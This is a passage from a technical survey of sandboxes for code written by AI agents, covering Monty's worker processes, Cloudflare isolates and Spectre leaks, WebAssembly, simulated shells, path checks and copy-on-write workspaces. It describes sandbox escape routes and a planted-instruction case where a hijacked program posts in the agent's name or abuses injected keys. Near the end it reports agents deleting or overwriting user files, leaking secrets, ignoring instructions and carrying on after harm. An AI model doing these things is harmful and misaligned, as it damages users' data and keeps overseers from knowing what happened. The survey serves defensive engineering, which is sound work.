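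Over a million attacks in the first round uncovered a single issue, and Pydantic called this result "a testament to the design choices". The result is weak evidence of security, because one person found the issue in less than two days and most of the requests may have been crude or repetitive. Two months without an escape in the second round is better evidence. Still, a working escape could be worth more than $10,000 to someone who wanted to attack a company using Monty, and that person would have had no reason to report it.

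The first two rounds also tested only the interpreter. When their code called a host function, participants supplied the result themselves, so they could not exploit the carelessly written functions that a real application might give an agent.

### Moving Monty into a separate process

Monty originally ran inside the harness's process. Prefect pointed out the danger when it explained why it was helping to fund Pydantic's second round: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." Between May and August 2026, Pydantic moved Monty into separate worker processes that the harness starts and controls.

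The Python and JavaScript packages no longer offer a way to run Monty inside the harness because, according to the package page for version 1.7.0, hostile code can always trigger some memory errors that crash the interpreter (Pydantic, 2026). Developers who use Rust can still run it there, but docs.rs' *Crate monty* warns that an interpreter crash would crash their whole program.

With a worker process, a crash destroys only one session. The harness receives an error message and the pool starts a new worker.

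Monty's workers also start with no environment variables, apart from one system setting on Windows. Developers often use these variables to pass access keys to a program, and a new process normally inherits a copy of them. If the server in the first bounty round had used such workers, the secret Kwan read would not have been in the worker's memory.

A separate process also lets the harness stop code by having the operating system kill the worker. This is useful because Monty checks its own time limit only at certain points in a program, so code that gets stuck between two of these points can run past the limit. The worker is killed this way only if the developer has set a time limit or a deadline, and by default a pool on the developer's own machine has neither.

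Running Monty in a pooled worker adds little delay, but Pydantic's measurements don't show exactly how much. In the launch article, the embedded version took about 4.5 microseconds (0.0045 milliseconds) to run a short program that called one host function. Starting a session in a pooled worker takes 0.80 milliseconds if the pool has been idle and 0.04 milliseconds if it hasn't, or almost 180 times and about nine times as long. These ratios are rough because the worker tests used a different program and a later version of Monty.

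Either way, few agents would run noticeably slower. Type checking raised the time in the launch test to 4.8 milliseconds, so it adds several times as much time as using a worker process does. A program that calls many host functions slows down more, because each call sends messages between two processes. If each call takes about 0.04 milliseconds, as a command to an existing worker does, the 1,000 suspensions that Monty allows by default would add roughly 40 milliseconds.

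The worker process does little to contain code that escapes the interpreter. Pydantic acknowledges that the worker runs with the same operating-system privileges as the application that started it, and Monty adds no container or kernel filter on system calls. Escaped code could therefore open the application's files, connect to the internet and start other programs. The empty environment keeps keys out of the worker's memory but does not protect a key stored in a settings file on disk. Pydantic's *Worker execution* explains that the harness kills a single process and relies on workers never starting another, so escaped code could survive a forced stop by starting a second process.

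A worker can also serve one session after another, so escaped code might read a later user's data unless the developer gives every session a new worker.

To protect the application's machine, a developer has to put an operating-system boundary around the workers or run them elsewhere. Pydantic sells a version that runs them in a container, which contains no application files for escaped code to access. With the client and server in separate containers on one machine, starting a session took 1.7 milliseconds in the fastest of 100 attempts, and ten commands took 4.9 milliseconds. A real network would add delay. Sessions don't have to wait for a container to start, because the service's container is already running. However, the container holds workers for several sessions, so it protects the application better than it protects one customer from another.

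## JavaScript isolates and WebAssembly

Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on servers around the world, puts programs from many customers in a single operating-system process. Schwarzl and Pedersen report in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* that tens of thousands of customers can share one process. The service, called Workers, uses V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each program, or Worker, gets its own isolate, which is an instance of V8 with a separate heap (the memory that holds the program's objects). V8 supports the whole JavaScript language and, unlike interpreters such as Monty, turns it into machine code as it runs.

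JavaScript itself keeps the isolates apart. The language has no operation that turns a number into a memory address, so a program can use only the objects it creates or is given. The kernel's protection between processes doesn't separate the programs, because they all run in the same process.

Sharing a process saves a lot of computing power. Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, measured the overhead of forcing Workers into separate processes. Typical Workers, which finish in under a millisecond and use little memory, needed 8 times as much processor time and 2 to 5 times as much memory. An unusually demanding Worker needed only about 60% more processor time and 20–70% more memory. Their prototype was not optimised, but the contrast makes sense because the fixed overhead of a process weighs most on short programs, which agents often write.

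### One run of a Dynamic Worker

Dynamic Workers, which Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026) announced in March, let one Worker create another and give it code that a model has just written. Varda, Pai and Gupta, in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, give the example of an agent that summarises Alice's recent messages in a chat room:

1. The harness, which is itself a Worker, gives the model a short description of the chat room's functions. The model writes a program that uses them.
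2. The harness passes the program's text to Cloudflare's loader, along with a stub for the chat room. A stub is a stand-in object that forwards each call to the harness. The harness also turns off the program's network access.
3. The loader creates an isolate, usually on the same machine as the harness and often in the same thread.
4. The program asks the stub for the last 1,000 messages. The harness runs the real function with its own authority and returns them.
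5. The program keeps Alice's messages and returns only those, so the model doesn't have to read the other messages.
6. The harness discards the isolate.

The stub's functions are host functions, so they carry the same risk as those a developer gives to Monty. The chat room in the example also has a function for posting messages, which isn't needed to write a summary. If someone planted instructions in the chat, a hijacked program could use that function to post in the agent's name.

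Varda and colleagues say an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. They describe this as "around 100x faster" than a typical container and 10 to 100 times more memory-efficient, but they don't describe a test. If "a few" means 3 to 5 milliseconds, an isolate starts 40 to 65 times faster than the Docker container that Pydantic timed at 195 milliseconds. Cloudflare (2026) announced in September that its containers now start six times faster than before. If isolates used to start 100 times faster than those containers, they would now start about 17 times faster.

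In the earlier 40-step task, a new isolate at every step would add about 0.2 seconds to the 120 seconds of model time, and a new Docker container at every step would add about 8 seconds. Few users would notice the difference, but the operator may care about the extra memory containers use. Because isolates take little time and memory to create, it is also practical to discard the sandbox after each step, so that nothing one program leaves behind can affect the next. Varda and colleagues warn that developers are tempted to reuse a container for several tasks when containers start slowly.

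Their listed price was $0.002 per day for each different Worker loaded, waived during the beta, plus the usual charges for processor time and requests. The 40-step task would cost 8 cents at that rate. Varda and colleagues expect the charge to be negligible next to the cost of the model.

### Blocking the network and adding credentials

A developer can cut a Dynamic Worker off from the network entirely, so any attempt to connect produces an error. Cloudflare's *Egress control* recommends this as the most secure design, with stubs for the few services the program needs.

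The alternative is a gateway, which is code the developer writes to receive every outgoing request and block, change or record it. A gateway suits programs that use existing libraries for web services. It is harder to make safe because it has to work out what each request would do before allowing it, and web requests can carry many details that matter. Varda and colleagues find it easier to write a stub that offers only the permitted actions.

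The gateway can also add access keys to requests once they have left the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests. This is called credential injection. In Cloudflare's example, the agent's program requests data from `api.example.com` without a key. The gateway recognises the address, adds the key and forwards the request.

A hijacked program can still use the key without seeing it. If the key allows deletion, the program can request a deletion and the gateway will authorise it. The example gateway also forwards requests to all other addresses, without the key, so a developer who copied it unchanged would let the program send data anywhere. Credential injection therefore needs a list of allowed destinations and a key with narrow permissions.

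### Bugs in V8 and the layers around it

All of this depends on V8 working correctly. Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, and that V8's attack surface is more complicated. Much of the difficulty comes from V8's compiler, which makes assumptions about a program to produce fast machine code. A mistaken assumption can lead it to remove a check the program needs. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) traces many V8 security bugs to such logic errors. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language like Rust would not prevent them, because the fault is in the code the compiler generates.

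Cloudflare therefore surrounds V8 with other defences. Varda and colleagues report that it installs V8's security fixes within hours, sooner than Chrome does, and scans code for malicious patterns. Kernel restrictions on the whole process limit what escaped code can do to the machine. Cloudflare also separates customers by risk and moves some Workers into private processes. A Worker gets a private process when a developer attaches a debugger, for example, because the debugging interface has received less security testing than the rest of V8.

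Kernel restrictions on a process don't protect customers whose code runs inside it from each other. In *Safe in the sandbox*, Corry and Gupta describe two defences that do. One is the V8 sandbox, an engine feature that limits the damage from corrupted memory. Programs normally find data through pointers, which are full memory addresses, so an attacker who corrupts a pointer may be able to reach any data in the process. The V8 sandbox replaces the pointers in a heap with offsets from a fixed starting point. These offsets are too short to reach anything outside an 8-gibibyte region, and Cloudflare gives each isolate its own region.

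The other defence uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that labels areas of memory and lets each thread use only the areas whose keys it holds. Cloudflare has about 12 keys for thousands of isolates, so many isolates must share a key. If Cloudflare assigned keys at random, the processor would block about 92% of attempts to read another isolate's heap, because the two isolates would have different keys 11 times out of 12.

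Corry and Gupta raise this to 100% for a common attack that corrupts an array's size or index to reach beyond the sandbox. Such an access can reach at most 32 gibibytes, or four neighbouring regions. Cloudflare assigns the keys in strict rotation, so none of those neighbours has the same key. Leaving 32 gibibytes empty between regions would also work, but it would cut the number of regions that fit in a process from about 16,000 to about 3,300. The guarantee holds only if attackers can't run their own machine code, which could turn the keys off.

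### Timing leaks between programs in one process

A program can sometimes read another's private data even if V8 has no bugs. When a program reaches a choice, the processor saves time by predicting the outcome and working ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. Cached data takes less time to read, so a program can time its reads to work out what the discarded work accessed. Spectre is a family of attacks that use this effect to read data a program should not be able to access.

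Spectre is more dangerous when customers share a process because the processor can reach all of their data during speculative execution. Processor makers have issued updates that stop one process from influencing the processor's predictions in another, but Schwarzl and colleagues note that these updates do nothing within a single process. Chrome's developers responded by giving each website its own process.

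Cloudflare kept running Workers in shared processes but tried to deny them accurate clocks. A Worker's clock doesn't advance while it computes, and it can't start extra threads to count time. In 2021, Schwarzl and colleagues showed in a test that data could still leak at 120 bits per hour. They proposed Dynamic Process Isolation, which counts certain processor events during each run and moves a suspicious Worker into its own process. The Worker keeps running there, so a false alarm slows it down but doesn't break it.

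The monitoring slowed Workers by about 2% and wrongly flagged 0.61% of them. If the wrongly flagged Workers were typical light ones, moving them to separate processes would raise total processor time by about 4%, whereas moving every Worker would multiply it by eight. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that their method was statistically as secure as running every Worker in its own process.

Later research by Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh overturned that conclusion. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) leaked an access token from one Worker to another on Cloudflare's live service, at up to 12 bits per second and with 99% accuracy. The deployed detector did not isolate the attacking Worker in time. At 12 bits per second, a 32-character key would take about 21 seconds to leak once the attacker had found it, compared with over two hours at the 2021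 rate.

The researchers attacked only their own Workers and got their best results at night, on a lightly loaded machine. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used such an attack. Before the paper appeared in August 2026, the company had improved the detector and deployed the V8 sandbox and memory keys. Schwarzl and colleagues concluded that software defences alone had not been enough and that hardware-enforced isolation was necessary. Their conclusion is more credible because Schwarzl works at Cloudflare and helped design the earlier defence. Schwarzl and Pedersen consider the new defences incomplete too, because other forms of Spectre may still work and the number of keys is limited.

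A leak between isolates could also expose injected credentials. The gateway hides the key from the agent's program, but the key stays in the memory of the harness Worker, which often runs in the same process. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, a research system that keeps secrets in another process or on another machine and inserts them into requests from there. Developers have to mark each secret by hand, and it is unclear whether the system could handle Cloudflare's traffic. Blocking the network should also help, because the researchers see no way to stop a program from measuring time accurately if it can contact outside servers.

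### How WebAssembly confines a program

WebAssembly provides similar isolation for programs in other languages. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C or Rust into a WebAssembly module. The module's data sits in linear memory, a single block with addresses that start at zero. The runtime, the program that runs the module, stops the module if it tries to read or write outside that block. A memory bug in a C program can still corrupt the program's own data, but it can't overwrite the harness's data.

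A WebAssembly module's instructions are stored outside linear memory, so a program can't write new instructions into its data and run them. Cloudflare's *Python Workers redux* describes this separation as the key to most of WebAssembly's security guarantees. The separation doesn't rule out timing leaks, and researchers have demonstrated Spectre attacks from both WebAssembly and JavaScript.

A module also can't make system calls by itself. According to Morph's *WebAssembly Sandbox* (2026), a module can open a file or use the network only if the host supplies a function for doing so, called an import. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, is a standard set of imports for files, clocks and other services. A harness can use WASI to give a module access to one folder, and the module then can't open files elsewhere on the disk.

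### Why Python starts slowly in WebAssembly

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter, a C program, compiled to WebAssembly. Before Pyodide can run an agent's first line, the host has to load and start the interpreter and run the set-up code of every package the program imports. Pyodide alone was 6.4 megabytes in 2024, according to DevClass' *Cloudflare updates Workers platform with Python support*, and packages can be large too. Cloudflare found that a Python Worker with three common packages took about 10 seconds to start.

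Cloudflare reduced this to about one second by running a Worker's set-up code when the developer deploys it and saving a copy of the linear memory. New isolates load that copy instead of repeating the set-up. With the same three packages, Cloudflare measured average cold starts of 1.027 seconds for its service, 2.502 for Amazon's Lambda and 3.069 for Google's Cloud Run. However, Cloudflare tested Lambda without SnapStart, Amazon's feature for restoring saved memory, so the result mostly shows the benefit of doing set-up in advance.

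Fastly's *Python SDK Beta Now Available* claims that programs start in microseconds from a similar saved copy, with a new WebAssembly sandbox for every request, but it describes no test. Fastly makes the copy when the developer builds the program. An agent's program doesn't exist until the model writes it, so an operator can prepare only the interpreter and the packages the agent is likely to need. Any other package has to load during the task.

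Cloudflare ended the test period for its Python service in September (*Python Workers are now generally available*, 2026). For short programs written on demand, though, Varda and colleagues recommend JavaScript because it loads and runs much faster. They argue that the choice of language matters little when a model can write either. Their argument is reasonable for filtering messages, but less so for an analysis that depends on Python's scientific libraries.

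WebAssembly's execution speed depends on whether the runtime compiles the module in advance or interprets it. At the largest slowdowns *Lumos* reports, a calculation that takes 10 seconds in a warm container would take 11 seconds in a module compiled in advance and just over nine minutes in an interpreted one. Compiling Pyodide in advance speeds up the Python interpreter but doesn't compile the agent's own program, which the interpreter still runs instruction by instruction.

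### Akamai's nested sandboxes

Akamai, another company that runs code close to its customers' users, offers a technical preview of a WebAssembly sandbox for agents. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes two layers. The agent's own program runs in a WebAssembly sandbox, and the JavaScript or Python that the agent writes runs in a more restricted environment inside it. The sandbox blocks outgoing connections by default, and neither the agent nor its code can raise their execution limits. Code that escaped the inner layer would reach the agent's memory and anything the agent is allowed to contact, but it would still have to break out of WebAssembly to reach the host.

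The preview suits short, separate jobs. Each step finishes in about a minute, and the agent then stops until its next instruction, though it can store notes between steps. Akamai claims to avoid the delay of starting small virtual machines but gives no timings. It also promises that one customer's code "can never touch another's". Cloudflare's experience is a reason to doubt such a strong promise from any sandbox built into a language runtime, at least where customers share a process.

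### What isolates and WebAssembly give up

Unlike separate processes and virtual machines, neither technology puts a full hardware boundary around each customer. Cloudflare's memory keys restore part of this protection, but isolates must share the keys. An operator can run each customer's isolates or modules in a separate process, but this uses additional memory and processor time, which Schwarzl and colleagues measured in 2021.

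Many native packages, which contain code compiled for a particular processor and operating system, also stop working. Pyodide runs any package written purely in Python, but someone has to recompile native packages for WebAssembly. Cloudflare supports only packages that work with Pyodide, which include many but not all native ones.

The biggest limitation of isolates for coding agents is that they can't run ordinary Linux programs, such as a shell, a compiler, a database or a project's test suite. Cloudflare's virtual file system for Dynamic Workers lets an agent edit files but not run the programs they contain. Varda and colleagues call the need to write JavaScript the "only catch" compared with containers, which understates the difference. In April 2026, Cloudflare itself recommended Dynamic Workers for short pieces of code that call services or transform data. For agents that copy code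 repositories, install Python packages and build software, it recommended a separate product with a full Linux system.

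## Virtual file systems and simulated shells

Instead of running Linux, a developer can give an agent a program that imitates a shell. The agent writes the same `cat`, `grep` and `sed` commands it would use on a real computer, and the program computes their output. According to tinysandbox, an imitation shell written in Rust, agents are good at these commands because their training data contains many examples of them.

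just-bash, the simulated shell mentioned in the first section, had about 704,000 downloads a week in July 2026. Programmers have rebuilt it in other languages, including JustBash in Elixir and mark3labs' *go-bash* (2026) in Go.

### One command line through just-bash

Suppose a file called `sales.csv` holds the lines `London,40`, `Paris,25` and `London,15`, and the agent runs this command:

`cat sales.csv | grep London | sed 's/London/LDN/' > london.csv`

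On Linux, the shell would start three processes, and the kernel would carry text between them through pipes. just-bash does all the work inside the harness's own process, using code written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. just-bash's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for coding agents that work on the project, describes the design:

1. A parser splits the text into words and symbols and builds a syntax tree. Here the tree holds a pipeline of three commands and an instruction to send the final output to `london.csv`.
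2. An interpreter walks through the tree and looks up `cat` in a table of about 79 commands. Each entry is a TypeScript function that imitates the real program.
3. The `cat` function asks the virtual file system for `sales.csv`. By default, the virtual file system finds it in a tree of files and folders in memory and returns the three lines.
4. The interpreter gives this text to the `grep` function, which keeps the two London lines. It then gives those to the `sed` function, which changes "London" to "LDN".
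5. The interpreter writes the result to `london.csv` in memory. The harness receives the printed output (empty in this case), any error messages and an exit code of 0, which means success.

No step opens a real file or starts a process. A command fails if the program it names isn't in the table, even if the host has that program. The agent's next command can read `london.csv`, but it starts in the original folder with the original variables.

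just-bash handles files and command output whole, according to tinysandbox. To print the first line of a two-gigabyte log, `cat` would have to load the entire log before `head` could discard nearly all of it. tinysandbox is a competitor, but just-bash's own examples support the description, since each command in them returns its output as one piece of text. tinysandbox instead passes data along in small portions, as Linux does.

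### Where the files are stored

The commands don't need to know where a file comes from, so a developer can change the storage without changing the shell.

| Storage | Where reads come from | Where changes go |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | Memory | Memory |
| Overlay | A real folder, plus any changes in memory | Memory |
| Database or online storage | The database or storage service | The same place |
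| Direct mount | A real folder | The same folder, unless it is read-only |

Memory-only storage is the safest because no path leads to a host file. The files take up the harness's memory and disappear when the harness stops, unless it saves them. In-memory files for Monty have a default limit of 50 megabytes in total, according to Pydantic's *Filesystem Access*. tinysandbox can save the state of its in-memory files before a command and restore it if the command fails.

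An overlay applies copy-on-write to a real folder, reading the original files but keeping any changes in memory. If an agent edits a settings file, it can read back its edit while the file on disk stays the same. just-bash keeps changes between commands, so the agent can inspect the edit with its next command. Monty discards them when each command ends, so the next command reads the original file.

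Overlays can also run out of memory unexpectedly. Monty counts stored changes and temporary results against one limit for each mount, so a program can write a file larger than about half the limit and then fail to read it back, according to Pydantic's *Filesystem and sandbox boundary*.

Cloudflare's workspace for Dynamic Workers keeps its files in a database and treats a batch of edits as a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent renames a function in twelve files and the seventh edit fails, the workspace undoes the first six. With a series of ordinary `sed` commands, those six files would stay changed.

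Developers can connect tinysandbox to a database or online storage by writing eleven functions, such as one that reads part of a file from a given position. An agent could then read a few kilobytes of a terabyte-sized file without loading the rest. But each read may need a network request, which slows down programs that read many small files.

A developer can also combine storage types in one tree of folders. In Rivet's example, temporary files are in memory, code comes from a read-only host folder and data is in Amazon's S3 storage service. The agent uses ordinary paths for all three.

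### Why mounts are the weak point

With memory-only storage, a mistake in handling a path can at worst return the wrong virtual file. But when a virtual path leads to a real folder, the harness has to translate the agent's path into a real one and open the file with its own permissions, so the same mistake could expose anything the harness can read.

This also applies to overlays, because they read from the real disk. The *Threat Model* for gbash, another simulated shell, warns that the shell's overlays may not fully resolve symbolic links, which could let a script read files outside the intended folders.

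Overlapping mounts can undo a restriction. If a developer mounted a project as writable and its settings folder as read-only, the agent could still change the settings through the project's path. Monty does not allow mounts to overlap in this way.

A writable mount can also cause harm after the agent has finished. Test, build and version-control tools automatically load certain files from a project. If the agent changes one of these files, a tool on the host may later run the agent's code outside the sandbox. Pydantic therefore recommends writable mounts only for folders that contain no code or settings. Coding agents can rarely follow that rule because their job is to change code. Their users need to run the tests in a sandbox and review the changes before applying them to the real project.

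### Checking a path or starting from an open folder

Suppose a harness mounts the real folder `/srv/reports` at the virtual path `/data`. In a path, `..` means the parent folder, so `/data/../notes.txt` refers to a file outside the mount.

A simple harness treats the path as text. It replaces `/data` with `/srv/reports`, removes each `..` along with the folder name before it, and checks that the result still begins with `/srv/reports`. This catches the `..` in the example. The harness must compare complete folder names, though, because `/srv/reports-private` also begins with `/srv/reports`.

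The text check fails on symbolic links, which are disk entries that redirect to another path. If `latest` in the reports folder is a link to `/srv/finance`, the path `/srv/reports/latest/pay.csv` passes the check, but the kernel follows the link and opens `/srv/finance/pay.csv`.

The harness could use the operating system to find where the path really leads and check that location instead. But another program might replace a folder with a link after the check and before the harness opens the file, causing the harness to open something it hadn't checked.

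Monty avoids this gap by opening `/srv/reports` once, when the developer creates the mount. The kernel gives it a descriptor, a handle for the open folder. Every later file search starts from that handle instead of the top of the disk and can't leave the folder, so it doesn't follow the `latest` link to the finance folder. Because the limit applies during the search, no earlier check can go out of date. Monty resolves `..` before it touches the disk, turning `/data/../notes.txt` into `/notes.txt`, which belongs to no mount.

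Pydantic appears to have adopted this method recently. In August, Monty's documentation described finding a path's real location and checking it against the mount, but the current documentation describes the open-folder method.

just-bash still checks paths but takes extra precautions. By default, it refuses to follow symbolic links in real folders and doesn't let the agent create them. When it opens a file, it also tells the kernel to refuse if a link has taken the file's place since the check. These precautions seem reasonable for a folder that only the agent uses. If other programs change the folder at the same time, Monty's method is the better choice.

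The open-folder method makes Monty less compatible with ordinary projects. Monty rejects absolute symbolic links, even if the target is inside the mount. Its overlays reject all symbolic links, because a link to an edited file would lead to the old version on disk. Folders of installed JavaScript packages often contain links, and Pydantic lists them among the affected cases. If a program checks whether a blocked file exists, Monty reports that it doesn't, which could lead an agent to create the file again.

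Some paths also change their meaning. If `current` is a link to `releases/v2`, Linux takes `current/../notes.txt` to mean `releases/notes.txt`, but Monty opens `notes.txt`.

### What simulated shells leave unprotected

just-bash has no operating-system boundary between the agent's script and the harness. Its main protection is that the interpreter never turns shell text into JavaScript. While a script runs, just-bash also blocks JavaScript's most dangerous functions, but just-bash's threat model rates this extra layer as only moderately hard to bypass. The threat model excludes flaws in V8 and the kernel. Code that took control of the process could read everything in the harness's memory.

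just-bash stops runaway scripts mainly by counting operations. By default, it allows 10,000 commands in a script and 10,000 passes through any one loop. The harness can also cancel a script, but the cancellation takes effect only between statements, so one slow command could hold up the harness's other work. An older just-bash README warned that the shell was "not fully robust against DOS from input" (denial of service) and recommended isolating it in a separate process. The current README omits this warning.

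Memory is hard to limit when the shell shares a process with the harness. just-bash limits each string to 10 megabytes and each array to 100,000 elements, but these per-item limits don't cap the total. tinysandbox limits the agent's JavaScript to 64 megabytes of memory by default. It has no such limit for `jq`, a command that processes JSON, so a demanding `jq` command can keep taking more of the host's memory until it finishes or the time limit stops it.

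The *Threat Model* for Bashkit, another shell written in Rust, states how far its developers have dealt with each threat. It lists protection against endless loops in `awk`, a text-processing language, as partial because only a 30-second timeout stops them. It also leaves some risks to developers who use the shell, such as a script printing any secret they put in its environment variables.

Bashkit runs Python with Monty directly in the host process, so it lacks the crash protection that Pydantic gained by moving Monty into separate workers. Bashkit recommends a separate shell instance for each customer, but these instances can share a process, where only Rust's memory safety keeps each customer's data separate.

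Developers of similar shells recommend adding a stronger boundary for riskier work. tinysandbox's developers advise using operating-system protection or a small virtual machine when hostile customers share a service. gbash is still alpha software, and its developers recommend containers or virtual machines for production work with sensitive data.

Custom commands can bypass the virtual file system. A developer might add a `convert` command that starts a real document converter on the host. It would look like any other command to the agent, but it would be a host function. If it accepted any file name, it would expose the real disk, just as `read_file` did in the Monty example. JustBash and just-bash both treat custom commands as trusted and don't sandbox them.

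### What simulated shells can't run

A simulated shell can't run ordinary Linux programs. An agent in just-bash can search and edit a project's source code, but it can't compile the code or install packages with `npm`. It also can't start a web server in the background and test it, because the shell never starts real processes. A developer can turn on Python, but it runs in WebAssembly and can't start other programs or load packages that contain compiled code.

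Simulated shells can also lack features. tinysandbox supports pipes and variables but not command substitution (inserting one command's output into another), background commands or wildcards such as `*.csv`. Its README describes the supported features as those "agents actually use", which is hard to believe because wildcards are among the first things people learn about the shell.

As with Monty, an agent can try another approach when a feature is missing, provided the shell reports a clear error. A shell that quietly gives a different answer is worse because the model has no reason to try again. Each of these shells has differences of this kind:

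- just-bash doesn't support 64-bit integers, so it can't calculate exactly with whole numbers above about 9 quadrillion. Current timestamps in nanoseconds are about 200 times larger, so a script that subtracts one from another could get the wrong result.
- tinysandbox uses Rust's pattern rules in `grep`. In real `grep`, the pattern `1+1` finds the text "1+1". Under Rust's rules, the plus sign means "one or more", so the same pattern finds "11" and misses "1+1".
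- Bashkit's `cut` and `tr` commands can silently lose data when the text contains accented letters or other characters outside basic English. Bashkit's developers note that agents often write such characters.

Execution limits can interrupt legitimate work. A loop over 25,000 spreadsheet rows would hit just-bash's default limit after 10,000, although the error message identifies the limit and the developer can raise it.

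Developers can find many differences between a simulated shell and the real programs by testing one against the other. just-bash's tests compare its output with recorded output from real bash, but a wider set of tests still has known failures. mark3labs warns that the output of some go-bash commands may change as the project corrects them, and advises developers to pin a version.

### How much time and memory a simulated shell saves

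tinysandbox claims that writing a word to a file takes "microseconds". The claim is plausible because the shell doesn't have to start a process, but tinysandbox gives no measurement. just-bash's README has no timings either. Neither project's README compares how often agents complete the same tasks in a simulated shell and a real one, which would show how much the missing features matter.

One remote sandbox added about 3 seconds to the earlier 40-step task. Even an instantaneous simulated shell would save only those 3 seconds, and a single retry after an unsupported command would cancel that saving.

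The case for simulated shells is stronger on memory. According to tinysandbox, an idle sandbox takes kilobytes, whereas the idle containers that Cheng and colleagues measured took about 50 megabytes each. Containers for 1,000 idle agents would therefore need about 50 gigabytes. Simulated shells would need about 10 megabytes if each took 10 kilobytes, plus space for any files the agents kept in memory.

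## Copy-on-write workspaces for changes to real files

An agent that has to compile a project or run its tests needs real programs and files, but it doesn't have to change the original files while it works. A copy-on-write workspace lets programs read the project's real files and stores the agent's changes somewhere else. Afterwards, someone either commits the changes, which applies them to the real project, or discards them. The overlays in Monty and just-bash do this only for code in their own interpreters. An operating-system-level workspace also covers compilers, package managers and any other program the agent starts.

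### One edited file, from first read to commit

Suppose an agent has to raise a time limit in `settings.json`. OverlayFS, a copy-on-write file system included in Linux, combines a lower folder, which holds the originals, with an upper folder, which starts empty. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, describes how it handles each operation:

1. The agent reads the file. The upper folder has no `settings.json`, so OverlayFS returns the original.
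2. An editor opens the file for writing. OverlayFS copies the whole file into the upper folder, even if the editor never changes it.
3. The editor saves the new time limit in the copy. Later reads find the copy first, so the project's tests use the new limit.
4. The agent deletes `old.json`. OverlayFS keeps the original but puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper folder, which hides the file from the agent.

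To discard the session, the harness deletes the upper folder. Committing takes more work because OverlayFS has no commit operation, as Wang and Zheng note in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026). The harness has to copy the changed files into the real project and delete the files that the agent deleted.

### Four ways to build the workspace

OverlayFS runs inside the kernel and works well for a single session. It slows down if the agent needs to return to several earlier points, because each saved point freezes the current upper folder and adds a new one on top, and a read may then have to search every layer. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that copies whole running desktops, reports measurements of this effect. The first read of an unchanged 1-megabyte file took about 1.3 milliseconds with no extra layers and 5.7 milliseconds with 50, so a program that read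 1,000 such files would take about 4.4 seconds longer. Reads of data already in the newest layer stayed at about 1.4 milliseconds.

Renaming is also slow, because OverlayFS copies an original file in full even when the agent only changes its name. By default, attempts to rename an original folder fail, so programs such as `mv` copy everything inside it instead.

Wang and Zheng's BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so users don't need administrator rights. But the kernel forwards file requests to it, which adds an extra trip between the kernel and the program for each request. In their tests, creating a workspace took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 megabyte. Discarding the same changes took 0.3 and 0.9 milliseconds.

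Once the agent starts working, BranchFS can be much slower than the normal file system. Wang and Zheng measured reads at 19% of normal speed, or 82% when the kernel read unchanged files directly. Their writes were slightly faster than normal, but only because BranchFS doesn't ensure that data is safely on disk until the commit. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found writes about 85% slower than normal. Part of the difference is probably because they used 4-kilobyte requests where Wang and Zheng used 64-kilobyte ones, so the same amount of data needed 16 times as many requests. When Zhong and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel on BranchFS, a 20-second build took over two minutes longer. An agent that compiles large projects would lose far more time during the build than it saved when creating the workspace.

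A harness can also intercept each file operation and redirect the writes, as the Sandlock sandbox does. In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in a user-space kernel based on gVisor, which already handles all the agent's file operations. Their system needs neither administrator rights nor a new kernel module, which they say can take weeks for IT to approve on a shared computer.

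The remaining method relies on file systems that let files share blocks, the small units in which a disk stores data. Cloning a file creates a second file that points to the same blocks. When the agent changes part of the clone, the file system writes new blocks only for that part. A small edit to a cloned 10-gigabyte database file takes little extra space, whereas OverlayFS and BranchFS would copy all 10 gigabytes. Apple's APFS and the Linux file systems btrfs and XFS can do this, but ext4, another common Linux file system, can't.

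Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, describes a system that gives each coding agent a cloned project inside a sandbox. Zhao timed several ways to prepare a separate copy of a project with 1,000 files and 78 megabytes of data:

| Method | APFS | btrfs | ext4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS | 6.3 ms | 15.6 ms | 35.1 ms |
| `cp`, sharing blocks where possible | 99 ms | 9.9 ms | 30.6 ms |
| `git worktree add` | 125 ms | 57 ms | 64 ms |

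Aegis OS is fastest on a Mac because APFS can clone a whole folder at once. On Linux, `cp` was slightly faster than Aegis OS. All these times are short compared with a three-second model reply, so saving disk space is a better reason to share blocks. Ten agents that each changed 25 files used a total of 19.5 megabytes on APFS, while ten full copies would have used 781 megabytes.

### What agents do wrong with files

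Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent had caused harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, so a workspace that covers only the project would miss much of it.

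Among cases with a reported outcome, 40% ended in permanent loss of some or all of the data, or in another irreversible effect. In 68% of the cases that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. These figures don't show how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a harmless mistake.

Many of the errors were mundane. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell reads `~` as that folder. Others ignored instructions or lost them when the harness shortened a long conversation.

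The harness contributed to 218 of the 290 cases. A common weakness was checking commands by their text. A rule against `rm`, the usual delete command, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file, and a harmless-looking build command can run a script that deletes files. Users contributed to 105 cases, mostly by approving everything automatically.

### How YoloFS stages changes and asks permission

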